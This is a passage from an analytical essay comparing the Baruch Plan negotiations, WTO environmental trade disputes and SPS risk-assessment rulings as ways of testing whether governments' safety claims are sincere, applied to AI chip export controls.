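The order of the stages in Baruch's plan put the early risk on the Soviet Union, which would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and atomic plants while the Americans went on making bombs. The United States could have used that information to choose bombing targets. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, thought the stages would take at least five years, according to the U.S. State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946). If a treaty had taken effect in January 1947, the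 United States might have kept its bombs until 1952. It could also have withdrawn halfway through, after learning a great deal while giving up little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made the same objection. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium supplies, and Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. An editor's note to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* records that after Wallace's criticism became public in September, Baruch called Wallace's account of the plan "misinformation or complete distortion". Truman had already demanded Wallace's resignation over the wider dispute about Soviet policy.

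The argument over the veto was less important than it looked, because if a great power broke the treaty and built bombs, the others could threaten war with or without a Security Council vote. Acheson and Wallace both made this point. But the United States and its allies held most of the votes at the UN, so the veto was the Soviet Union's only formal protection against them. Baruch had also told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

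### What outsiders could see at the time

An American government would have wanted working controls before it gave up its bombs whether it was sincere or expected the controls never to work, so the public evidence in 1946 supported very different readings. A week after Baruch's speech, The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, called the American attitude "responsible and enlightened". The Soviet newspaper Pravda asked why the Americans would go on making bombs for most of the transition. Time had reported in May that American officials saw the bomb as a restraint on Soviet power.

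In July, while the commission was negotiating, the armed forces tested two atomic bombs on warships at Bikini Atoll, which looked like a threat to a suspicious observer. The plans for the tests predated Baruch's appointment. In February the secretary of state, James Byrnes, sent the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, a message about them, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the Soviet Union (Kennan)*. Byrnes wrote that he had suggested inviting the twelve governments on the commission. Zaidi and Dafoe connect the tests with rivalry between the American armed services, each of which wanted a larger part in atomic policy. This doesn't rule out an intention to impress Moscow, but it makes the timing alone poor evidence of one.

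Baruch kept the proposal to spread dangerous atomic plants around the world, even though he admitted that a country that seized one might build a bomb within 12 months. This counted in Washington's favour, because a government that cared only about its monopoly would have had good reason to drop the proposal.

At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Nothing came of the report because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council. Truman called the vote a tribute to the plan's fairness. But nine of the ten governments that voted for it had no bombs to give up and no secret bomb programme as advanced as Stalin's, so they risked less than the United States or the Soviet Union.

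### What American officials told each other

The American papers show that some officials wanted international control of atomic weapons, some wanted to keep the American lead in them, and some wanted both. The best example of wanting both is a top-secret Joint Chiefs of Staff paper from early 1946, *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission*. The military planners wrote that failure to agree on controls would certainly lead to an atomic arms race. They thought the United States should take the lead in creating controls before other countries had bombs, because American industry was concentrated in a few places and therefore especially vulnerable to atomic attack.

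The same planners advised that "progress should not be hurried". They opposed sharing technical information before safeguards were in place and, for the moment, exchanging any information on raw materials. Taken separately, the first half of the paper suggests that the American military would press for a treaty and the second half that it would stall, but the planners' reasons for both concerned American security.

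Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, was more openly interested in the bomb's advantages. In a June 1946 letter to Baruch (*The Chief of Staff to the Commander in Chief*), he wrote that having it should help in negotiating peace treaties with the wartime enemies. He wanted no limit on American production until the inspection system had been tested and the Allies had ratified those treaties, though ratification had nothing to do with whether atomic controls worked.

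Baruch's delegation met senior officers in New York in August. According to the notes of the meeting, Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, although the public seemed to think it had. The public had reason to, because Baruch had said in his speech that America "stands ready to proscribe and destroy this instrument", but in his formal terms he said only that the bombs would be "disposed of" under the treaty. John Hancock, Baruch's deputy, admitted that the delegation hadn't decided whether any bombs should ultimately remain. General Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the UN. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another of Baruch's advisers, thought that having no bombs at all would fit the UN's aims better.

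Groves wanted the negotiations to make the plan look fair and reasonable to the world, whether or not the Russians were likely to accept it. Then, if they refused, the government could count on support for whatever it did next, especially from American scientists. Hancock said he had carefully avoided the word "compromise" in public because the delegation did not intend to compromise on the plan's basic principles. He also called those principles the minimum for a workable system.

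Although these remarks sound cynical, a negotiator who believed in the plan would also want to look fair and refuse to weaken it. Eberstadt's remarks are easier to interpret. He opposed even discussing an alternative plan, because people might conclude that the first one had been meant to fail and that the real aim was an atomic alliance against Russia. He was speaking privately to colleagues who would probably have known about any such scheme, and he treated the idea as a damaging misunderstanding. Turner was willing to open all American industrial plants to inspection if other countries did the same. He also assumed that the authority would build its main plants in the territory of the five great powers, including the Soviet Union. It would be odd to plan for this in private while pursuing only a monopoly.

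Officials also kept secrets from each other, and some of those who seem to have been protecting the American lead didn't know how small it was. Groves had been quietly buying up the world's uranium for the United States and its allies, and in December 1945 he claimed to control 97% of world output. This made him confident that the Soviet Union was about twenty years from a bomb, but he couldn't explain why without revealing the purchases. In January 1946 one military plan assumed an American stock of 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were.

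### What the Soviet files added

While the Soviet Union accused Washington of protecting its atomic monopoly, it was working hard to build its own bomb. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Spies inside the American project helped the programme, and Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in August 1949.

The historian David Holloway discusses Stalin's correspondence with Molotov in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October 1946 Molotov publicly condemned the American plan as a way for the United States to keep its atomic monopoly. On 7 November he cabled Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control, and he suggested adding a call for inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later. The cables suggest that this change, which must have looked like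 a real concession to observers at the UN, was at least partly a response to bad publicity.

Dmitry Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, had already urged Molotov and Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the bomb programme, to change the Soviet position. He wrote that it was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. But he also thought that any international control body would probably be American in practice, so Soviet fear of the plan wasn't only propaganda.

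Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the talks but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. Stalin's charge of monopoly may have been sincere, but he would probably have rejected even a fairer plan.

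### What historians still dispute

After decades of research, historians still disagree about whether the Americans were sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe think Oppenheimer's group believed its plan could work. They are much less sure about Baruch, whom historians now regard as only weakly committed to international control, if at all. Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed his proposal as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Other historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite attribute more ordinary motives to him, such as vanity, caution about Soviet cheating and a wish to protect private industry. Eberstadt's remark in August fits poorly with Maddock's reading, though Baruch's advisers may not have known all his reasons.

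Truman's motives are also hard to judge. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko think he began his presidency more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his, but that by mid-1946 Soviet policy elsewhere had angered him and he had lost interest in international control of atomic energy. If they are right, the American government was more sincere when it commissioned the plan than when it defended it.

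Historians also disagree about whether a better offer would have succeeded. Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, argues that the two governments might well have reached an agreement if Washington had followed the approach of Acheson and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Stimson had first wanted to make cooperation conditional on political reforms in the Soviet Union, but he dropped that demand in September 1945, days before he retired. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed anyway, because monitoring strict enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to the Soviet Union's existence. The Soviet evidence makes their view more likely. Still, no document can show what the United States would have done if Stalin had accepted, and neither side made a sacrifice, such as pausing its bomb programme, that might have given the other better evidence of its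 intentions.

### Decades too late

A small country in 1946 had to decide whether to support Baruch's plan without seeing any of these papers. The Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) explains that until the Soviet archives began to open, scholars of Soviet nuclear policy worked mainly from American data and Soviet public statements. Skobeltsyn's letter was published in July 1991, and Holloway wrote about the newly released cables in 2020. The world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959, long before either publication.

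Earlier access might not have settled the matter either. An observer who read Leahy's letter in June 1946 would have concluded that Washington wanted to keep its lead, while one who read a candid letter from Oppenheimer would have concluded that it wanted international control of atomic energy. Both letters would have been genuine, but neither would have shown which official was going to win the argument, because the officials didn't yet know that themselves.

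Records on AI may be harder to collect than those on the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments ran and paid for early atomic research, whereas private companies develop most AI. Some of the best evidence about why the US government blocked or released a chip or a model will be in the files of Nvidia and Anthropic, and companies have no general duty to open their archives to historians.

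## How trade tribunals have judged environmental rules

Since the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work in 1995, trade judges have had to rule on whether governments used the protection of turtles, forests and clean air as an excuse to shield domestic producers from foreign competition. The judges rarely see a government's private papers, and they can't wait decades for archives to open. Their method largely avoids the question of what officials privately wanted.

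### The exceptions in Article XX

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, generally forbids its members to ban imports or exports, or to treat foreign goods worse than domestic ones. Article XX allows exceptions for aims listed in its ten paragraphs, (a) to (j), according to a guide to the case law by Japan's trade ministry, METI. Paragraph (b) covers measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Paragraph (g) covers measures to conserve natural resources that can run out, if the government also restricts production or consumption at home.

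A government that relies on Article XX must first show that its measure fits one of the listed aims. It must then satisfy the article's opening words, which lawyers call the "chapeau". Those words, as given in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, rule out applying a measure as "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in the same conditions, or as "a disguised restriction on international trade".

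Suppose a country bans refrigerators containing a gas that harms the ozone layer. The ban probably passes the first test. But if the country lets an ally keep selling refrigerators with the same gas, the ban fails the second test, no matter how sincerely the country's officials worry about ozone.

Few governments have passed both tests for using the WTO's general exceptions. Rangel (2022), in *WTO General Exceptions*, counted 48 attempts to use these exceptions or a similar set for services, and two succeeded. Rangel was writing for Public Citizen, an American consumer group that thinks the WTO is too hostile to regulation. The count may support that view, but it doesn't show that most environmental rules would fail, because foreign governments tend to sue over the rules they expect to defeat.

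### Why judges look at a rule's design

The leading case on hidden protection concerned alcohol. Japan taxed whisky, vodka and other spirits more heavily than shochu, a spirit made in Japan. The European Community, Canada and the United States complained under a GATT rule against taxes that protect domestic products. In *Japan – Taxes on Alcoholic Beverages* (1996), the WTO Appellate Body declined to sort through the many reasons legislators may have had. It looked instead for protection in "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure" of the tax. It found that the size of the gap between the tax rates could itself be evidence of protection, and it ruled against Japan.

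Judging a rule by its terms has practical advantages. Hundreds of members of a parliament may vote for the same law for different reasons. If judges relied on speeches, legislators would soon learn to talk about health and not mention the distillers. A rule's terms are harder to fake because they determine who bears the burden.

The price is that the judges' conclusions are about the rule and not about the people who wrote it.

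### Turtles and shrimp

Shrimp trawlers also catch sea turtles, which drown in the nets. In 1987 the United States required its own trawlers to use turtle excluder devices (trapdoors that let turtles escape) or to limit how long they towed their nets. The rule covered areas where shrimping killed many turtles, according to the WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998). In 1989 Congress banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect turtles in a comparable way.

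Officials at first applied the ban only to countries around the Caribbean and the western Atlantic. Environmental groups sued, and at the end of 1995 an American court ordered the government to apply it worldwide. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand then complained to the WTO. They had some reason to suspect protectionism, since American shrimpers had to pay for the devices and stood to gain if Asian competitors lost the American market.

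The first panel of judges ruled against the United States in May 1998. It objected in principle to making market access depend on another country's conservation policy, reasoning that the trading system would break down if every importer did the same. Five months later the Appellate Body rejected this reasoning. It accepted that turtles are a natural resource that can run out and that the ban matched a requirement for American boats, so the ban passed the first test, under paragraph (g).

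It failed the second because of how American officials had applied it:

- They demanded essentially the same programme as their own. If a country had no such programme, they could turn away its shrimp even when the boat had used an excluder device.
- They had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had made no comparable effort with the four that complained.
- They had given Caribbean and western Atlantic countries three years to adapt, and the Asian countries about four months.
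- They gave the countries they rejected no hearing, written reasons or appeal.

The first fault is especially hard to reconcile with concern for turtles, because they are no safer when officials refuse shrimp from a boat that let them escape. The court's deadline explains much of the third fault, which looks like favouritism. The Appellate Body found arbitrary and unjustifiable discrimination and saw no need to decide whether the ban was also a disguised restriction, so the United States lost the case without any finding that it had lied.

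The American government then kept the law but applied it differently. Under guidelines issued in 1999, a country could qualify with any comparably effective programme, and one that didn't qualify could still export shrimp from boats that used the devices. Officials promised to explain their provisional decisions and hear objections. They also opened talks on protecting turtles in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia, and offered training in using the devices.

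Malaysia sued again, arguing that the United States should have concluded an international agreement before banning anything. The WTO Appellate Body held in *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (2001) that serious, good-faith efforts to reach an agreement were enough. Otherwise any country could have blocked the ban by refusing to sign. Chang (2013) calls the 1998 and 2001 decisions the most important the Appellate Body had made on environmental trade measures.

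The panel in this second case considered whether the ban was a disguised restriction and decided it wasn't. One of its reasons was the American offer of technical help, since a government that wanted to keep Asian shrimp out would have little reason to teach Asian fishermen how to qualify. This is good evidence about the revised policy, but weaker evidence about what officials had wanted in 1996, because by 1999 they had lost a case and needed to comply.

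### A legitimate aim and a neglected rule

Malaysia and Indonesia, which produce most of the world's palm oil, later brought cases against the European Union. EU governments could count biofuels towards their targets for renewable energy in transport. But when farmers grow crops for fuel, food production may move into forests, and clearing a forest can release more carbon than the fuel saves.

In 2019 the EU adopted a test for this danger. A crop counted as high-risk if its planted area was expanding quickly and more than a tenth of the expansion was on carbon-rich land, such as forest or peat. Only palm oil met both conditions, and the EU decided to phase it out of the targets by 2030. Rapeseed, which European farmers grow, was unaffected.

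A threshold that names no country but catches only one crop looks suspicious, though someone concerned only with forests could easily have set it at the same level. According to the EU's figures, about 45% of palm oil's expansion since 2008 was onto forest land, compared with 8% for soy.

In March 2024, a WTO panel accepted that the EU had a legitimate environmental aim and could pursue it by restricting palm oil grown abroad, but still ruled for Malaysia on several points. The EU was relying on old figures because it had not reviewed its data on time. It had also promised to exempt palm oil that did not drive deforestation, but had designed and run the certification scheme so badly that producers could hardly use it. The panel found that these failures made the discrimination arbitrary or unjustifiable. It also ruled against a French fuel tax that treated biofuels from rapeseed and soy more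 favorably. In January 2025, a second panel reached similar conclusions in Indonesia's case.

Both sides claimed victory, with good reason. Malaysia had shown that the EU treated its producers unfairly, and the EU had established that it could restrict palm oil if it ran the scheme properly. The EU may have left its data outdated and the exemption flawed to protect rapeseed growers, or because an overworked office had other priorities.

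### How the EU's carbon border charge works

The largest current dispute over green protectionism concerns the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism, a charge on the emissions from making imported goods. European factories in heavy industry must hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. This gives companies a reason to move production to countries where emitting is cheaper, a shift economists call "carbon leakage". The EU has long discouraged this by giving factories many of their allowances free. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), a study by the climate research group Sandbag, explains that the EU created the border charge to replace those free allowances.

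The European Union's carbon border charge covers certain imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, electricity and hydrogen. Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023. For goods arriving from 1 January 2026, they must also buy one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases. Silva (2026) notes in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* that they may subtract an adjustment for the free allowances European producers still get, and any carbon price already paid abroad. The certificate price follows European allowance auctions and was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* (2026).

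Suppose a foreign mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel and has paid €15 in carbon tax at home. If the adjustment for free allowances covers 1.4 tonnes, the importer owes

(2.0 − 1.4) × €75.36 − €15 ≈ €30

on each tonne of steel. When the EU stops giving out free allowances, which it plans to do by 2034, the same steel would cost the importer

2.0 × €75.36 − €15 ≈ €136.

The mill's figures are invented, but they show why exporters worry more about the 2030s than about their first bill.

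### What exporters object to and stand to lose

The complaint from India, South Africa and other developing countries is mainly about fairness. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2025) traces much of it to the EU's decision to impose its own carbon price on imports without other countries' agreement. Indian officials argue that rich countries caused most of the warming so far and agreed in climate treaties to do more about it. Under a uniform carbon price, an Indian mill has to pay as much per tonne as a German one.

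China's Commerce Ministry complained in January 2026 that the EU had set unfairly high default emissions values for Chinese goods. The EU uses these values when an importer has no verified data. High defaults encourage exporters to measure their emissions, but a small factory that can't afford an inspector may have to accept the default values.

Exporters can lose business because of paperwork before anyone pays the carbon charge. Chandan Steel, an Indian company that exports about 40,000 tonnes a year, said some European customers who used to buy 20 to 25 tonnes at a time had disappeared (Das, 2026, *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*). Its director said they were buying finished steel goods instead, but thought it was too early to put a figure on the damage.

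Neder estimates China's costs. China sold the EU 11.2 million tonnes of the covered goods in 2025. If those goods had China's average emissions, importers would owe €1,385 million a year on them by 2034, or about €124 a tonne. But European prices should rise as European producers lose their free allowances, which would also benefit exporters and reduce the net cost to €935 million.

If China sent Europe only its cleanest products, the estimated fees would fall to €303 million, and Chinese exporters would gain €147 million overall. This would be easy for flat steel, since the exports covered by the charge are only 0.8% of Chinese production. The charge could therefore give European producers little protection, and it would do little for the climate if the mills sold their dirtier steel elsewhere.

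### The EU's reply and where the dispute stands

The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) describes the charge as a tool to prevent leakage and promote decarbonisation around the world. The EU's main defence is that foreign and European producers should face the same carbon cost, and it can point to its deductions for carbon prices paid abroad. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission recognised carbon-pricing systems in China, India, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and several other countries. An exporter whose government charges for carbon can lower its bill even if that government has not copied the European system, much as Asian countries could qualify with their own turtle programmes after 1999.

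The deduction counts only what a producer has actually paid. China gives its factories many free allowances, so Neder expects their discounts to be very small. This is consistent as long as the EU also adjusts for its own free allowances. *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission proposed giving European industry more of them. If the EU did so without reducing the charge on imports to match, its claim of equal treatment would be false, and a complainant would have a much stronger case.

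On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 further product categories from 2028. Most are industrial goods made largely of steel or aluminium, so the change may close the route that Chandan Steel's former customers have been using. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) gives the criteria for choosing them:

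- carbon costs make up at least 5% of the product's total cost;
- imports supply at least 10% of the EU market;
- making the product causes at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

The first and third conditions measure pollution, while the second measures foreign competition, which a protectionist would also look for. The second condition has an environmental justification, since production is less likely to have moved abroad if Europe hardly imports the product. The yearly value of covered imports would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion.

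Both institutions still have to adopt the deal formally. Importers had bought no certificates by early December, because sales begin on 1 February 2027 and the first are due by 30 September. Russia started a WTO complaint in 2025, but no panel has ruled on the charge.

Opposition has since grown. In August 2026, environment ministers of the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, rejected carbon border charges as trade barriers (Choubey, 2026, *BRICS Ministers reject carbon border adjustment mechanisms as trade barriers*). Developing countries raised the objection again in November at the COP31 climate talks in Turkey, which ended without an agreed political declaration. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), an account by a campaign network sympathetic to those countries, attributes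 the failure mainly to the EU's demands on fossil fuels, not to the border charge.

India opposes the EU's carbon border charge but has also been adapting to it. In October it agreed with the EU to cooperate on carbon pricing and on monitoring emissions, as webindia123's *India-EU discuss carbon markets, CBAM implementation and technical cooperation* (2026) reported. India can adapt because the charge lets exporters reduce what they owe.

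### What carries over to AI

Environmental barriers usually restrict imports, whereas chip controls restrict exports and so favour domestic chip buyers. WTO judges ruled on a similar case in 2014. China had limited exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and said it was conserving them and reducing pollution. The United States, the EU and Japan complained, and the judges ruled against China. Its limits on mining and use at home did not match the burden on foreign buyers, so Chinese manufacturers kept better access to the metals.

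Applying the same test to AI means checking whether a government also restricts its own companies. The American chip rules don't, which counts against them as safety measures. It matters much less if they are judged as national security measures, for which the GATT has a separate exception.

A bigger difference is that carbon emissions are easier to measure than the dangers of AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, and an inspector can estimate how many tonnes a mill emits. If the mill cuts its emissions, its customers will pay less. Many of the dangers of AI are forecasts, and no inspector can measure how much a data centre in Brazil adds to the risk of an engineered pandemic. Operations and chip scores are easy to count, but taking every precaution doesn't change how many chips a buyer has. This makes it hard to give foreigners the freedom to reach the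 same result in their own way, as the United States eventually did for shrimp exporters.

Regulators can measure some intermediate factors, such as how well a data centre resists theft or how often a model complies with malicious requests. The lessons of the shrimp case apply almost unchanged to AI restrictions that depend on these factors. Officials can accept a foreign safeguard that works as well as their own, as the Diffusion Rule allowed equivalents to the American cloud standard. They can approve a careful hospital in a country they distrust, just as they accepted shrimp from careful crews. They can also give reasons and hear appeals, neither of which requires measurement. Lutnick's June 2026 order did none of these things.

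These changes don't require a government to admit to a hidden motive or an excluded state to prove one. Malaysia showed that the data were out of date, even though it couldn't show that the EU wanted to protect rapeseed.

Of all the features of trade tribunals, their pace is the least suited to disputes over AI chips. Indonesia complained about the palm oil rules in December 2019 and waited five years for a ruling. In less than half that time, the United States more than quadrupled the performance threshold for chips that China might be allowed to buy. If a panel took five years to rule on a chip ban, the chips in question would probably be obsolete by then.

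## Requiring a scientific risk assessment

The EU lost part of its palm oil case because it had let its data go out of date. A separate WTO treaty on food, animal and plant health, the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement, 1994), requires more than current data. Under it, a government that blocks imports on health grounds has to show that science supports the barrier. Excluded states could demand the same for AI, so that a government that calls a chip or a model too dangerous to export would have to produce the assessment behind the claim.

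### What the SPS Agreement requires

A risk assessment is a documented scientific evaluation of how likely and how serious a harm is. The agreement's main duties are these:

- Article 2.2: a government may restrict trade only as far as necessary to protect life or health, and may not keep a barrier without sufficient scientific evidence.
- Article 5.1: it must base the barrier on a risk assessment that suits the circumstances.
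- Article 5.5: it may not treat comparable risks differently without good reason, if the result is discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.
- Article 5.6: it may not restrict trade more than it needs to reach its chosen level of protection.
- Article 5.7: if the evidence is insufficient, it may act provisionally on the information it has, but it must look for more and review the barrier within a reasonable time.

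Each government decides how much protection it wants. A country can aim for almost no risk of a plant disease that its neighbour tolerates, and judges then check whether its trade barrier fits the evidence and the level of protection it chose. Under Article 5.8, an exporting country may ask for the reasons behind a barrier that doesn't follow international standards, and the importing government must give them.

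### Hormones in beef

In the 1980s the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, banned growth hormones for beef cattle and stopped imports of beef from treated animals. The United States and Canada, where far more farmers used the hormones, complained. In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body ruled that the Europeans had breached Article 5.1.

The Europeans had relied heavily on 1987 studies by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which showed that these kinds of hormones can cause cancer. The judges accepted this as evidence of a general danger. But the studies did not examine the traces of hormone that Europeans would have eaten in meat from treated cattle. Most scientists who had examined those traces concluded that the meat was safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice.

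The Appellate Body set a standard that governments could meet. It required no minimum probability of harm, and it let governments rely on a respected minority of scientists or use another country's assessment. It also let them consider the danger that farmers would misuse the hormones and inspectors would miss it, which the Europeans had mentioned but not assessed. The ruling on misuse would matter a great deal for AI, because many of the feared harms come from misuse.

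A lower panel had wanted proof that European officials took the studies into account when they wrote the ban. The Appellate Body rejected this because it would have meant asking what particular people were thinking. It asked only whether the evidence reasonably supported the ban. Under this test, a rule with enough evidence behind it is justified even if the officials who adopted it never read the assessment, and sincere fear does not make up for a lack of evidence.

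The case also tested Article 5.5. European farmers could give piglets carbadox, a feed additive that causes cancer, with no limit on the traces left in pork. The judges found no good reason for treating carbadox so much more leniently than the hormones. The hormone ban had also failed the scientific test, but the judges still overturned the lower panel's finding that it was a disguised restriction on trade, because European beef farmers had to obey the same ban, consumers were anxious about cancer, and scandals over black-market veterinary drugs had made the worry about misuse credible.

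### Salmon and bait

Australia banned imports of uncooked salmon, saying it wanted to protect its own fish from disease. But it admitted frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which the expert evidence suggested were at least as likely as salmon to bring in disease. Anglers put bait straight into the water, whereas most salmon is eaten. Canada complained, and in 1998 the WTO Appellate Body found that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade.

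It relied on several warning signals, none of which would have been enough alone. The difference in treatment was unjustified and large, since Australia banned one product and let in the others, often without checks. Australia had no adequate risk assessment for the ban. A 1995 draft of an official report had recommended admitting salmon under certain conditions, but the final 1996 version recommended keeping the ban, and nobody explained the change. The lower panel suspected pressure from the Australian salmon industry.

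The judges called the lack of a proper assessment "a strong indication" that a measure is not really about health. A missing assessment is more likely under a protectionist motive than under a health motive, because a government that fears a disease has a reason to study it. The hormones case suggests that it is not enormously more likely, since a frightened public can get a ban before scientists finish their work.

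Washington's unexplained reversal on the H20 chip in 2025 was a similar warning sign, though it removed a barrier, while the unexplained change in Australia kept one in place. Both changes give reason to suspect that something other than the assessment decided the matter.

The salmon case also set out how Article 5.6 works. To show that a barrier is too strict, a complainant needs an alternative that:

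- is technically and economically feasible;
- achieves the level of protection the government has chosen;
- restricts trade significantly less.

Australia's own report had listed five options, from heat treatment to requiring only that exporters gut the fish. Australia said it wanted a very low risk rather than zero risk, but a total ban on uncooked salmon is a zero-risk policy. Canada still didn't win on this point, because the lower panel had examined a heat-treatment rule instead of the ban, and the Appellate Body lacked the facts to finish the analysis.

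Australia lifted its ban in July 1999 and issued new import conditions. Canada challenged those too, but according to Taylor, a panel upheld all but one of them. Australia could still restrict salmon imports once it had done a scientific risk assessment, and Taylor reads the outcome as evidence that the agreement leaves room for real health protection.

### Apples and fire blight

To keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease that attacks apple and pear trees, Japan accepted American apples only from disease-free orchards that had a 500-metre buffer zone and were inspected at least three times a year. The United States objected that ripe, healthy-looking apples don't spread the disease.

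The panel split the risk into steps. An infected apple would have to leave the orchard, and the bacteria would have to survive storage and shipping and reach a living tree in Japan. Scientists thought ripe apples without symptoms were unlikely to be infected, and nobody had demonstrated the last step by experiment.

Splitting up a danger in this way helps because the probabilities multiply. Suppose 1 apple in 10,000 is infected, the bacteria survive the journey in 1 infected apple in 10, and 1 surviving case in 100,000 reaches a tree. The chance that any one apple starts an outbreak is then

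(1 / 10,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100,000) = 1 in 10 billion.

If Japan imported 100 million apples a year, it could expect one outbreak in a century. (These figures are invented. If the last step were ten times as likely, Japan could expect an outbreak every decade.)

The panel called the real risk negligible and Japan's rules "clearly disproportionate" to it. The WTO Appellate Body agreed in 2003 that Japan had breached Article 2.2. Japan had argued that judges should defer to its caution because nobody knew how fire blight had crossed oceans. The judges replied that they had to assess the facts objectively and could listen to independent experts. Japan was entitled to worry that careless sorters or smugglers might let infected apples through, but it had not supported that worry with evidence, as it was required to do.

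Japan also invoked Article 5.7, arguing that its rules were provisional. WTO judges regard this article as a form of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act before science is certain. Prevost (2005) calls insufficient evidence the "trigger" for using the article. Evidence is insufficient when it doesn't allow an adequate risk assessment, so some remaining doubt is not enough. Japan didn't meet this condition because scientists had studied fire blight thoroughly.

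### What science cannot settle

Critics of the SPS Agreement object that science can't tell a society how much risk to accept. Suppose a hormone makes beef 5% cheaper, and toxicologists agree that it would cause one extra cancer a year in a country of 50 million people. The toxicologists have no special authority to say whether that risk is worth accepting. People may also reasonably refuse a small risk that somebody else puts in their food while accepting a larger one from wine. Article 5.5 of the agreement partly allows for this by requiring governments to consider that people take some health risks voluntarily.

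The agreement tries to separate the two questions by letting governments choose the level of protection and requiring scientific support only for the barrier. In practice they overlap, because someone has to decide which harms to study and how much evidence is enough, and those decisions depend partly on which mistake seems worse. Some scholars complain that WTO judges have given too little weight to social concerns, but the article *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* describes the Appellate Body's approach as rather sensitive.

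The judges became more deferential in a sequel to the hormones case. The EU had commissioned new studies and kept its ban, and the United States and Canada had kept their trade sanctions. A panel heard the scientists and in effect chose the ones it found more convincing. In 2008 the WTO Appellate Body held in *United States – Continued Suspension* that the panel should instead have asked whether the EU's assessment came from a respectable scientific source, was coherently reasoned and supported the measure. An assessment can pass this test even if most scientists disagree with it. The Appellate Body also criticised the panel for consulting two experts who had worked on the international assessments that the EU was disputing. It did not decide whether the new ban was lawful.

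This seems fairer to governments that face real uncertainty, but it also makes the test easier for an insincere government to pass. Respected AI researchers disagree so widely about the risk of catastrophe that almost any government could find a qualified scientist to support its restriction. Questions about consistency and alternatives have probably been the most useful for exposing a pretext since 2008, because a state can't answer them by hiring a sympathetic expert.

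### Why no tribunal will apply this to AI soon

The SPS Agreement covers trade barriers that a country imposes to protect people, animals and plants within its borders from pests, diseases and harmful substances in food. It does not cover AI. A country challenging a ban on chip exports at the WTO would have to use the GATT's general rule against export restrictions. If the ban were on access to a model over the internet, the country would probably need the separate treaty on services.

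The restricting state would then invoke the security exception. Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as a war or other emergency in international relations, or trade in goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment. The services treaty has a similar exception.

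A panel first interpreted this exception in 2019, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was obstructing Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Central Asia. Russia replied that only Russia could judge its own security needs. The panel disagreed, holding that judges can decide whether an emergency exists and that ordinary political or economic disputes don't qualify. Russia won anyway because its relations with Ukraine had involved armed conflict since 2014.

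The panel let each state define its essential security interests, provided it does so in good faith and doesn't relabel trade interests as security. The measure must also be a plausible way of protecting those interests. The further an emergency is from actual war, the more specifically the state has to explain what it is protecting.

Washington could therefore argue that its chip rules keep supplies from China's army, or that tension with China amounts to an emergency. The first argument fits the reasons officials have published since 2022. Neither would require a risk assessment, since a plausible connection is enough. A state that cites "national security" faces an easier legal test than one that cites "safety", so it has a reason to cite national security even if its officials mainly fear accidents.

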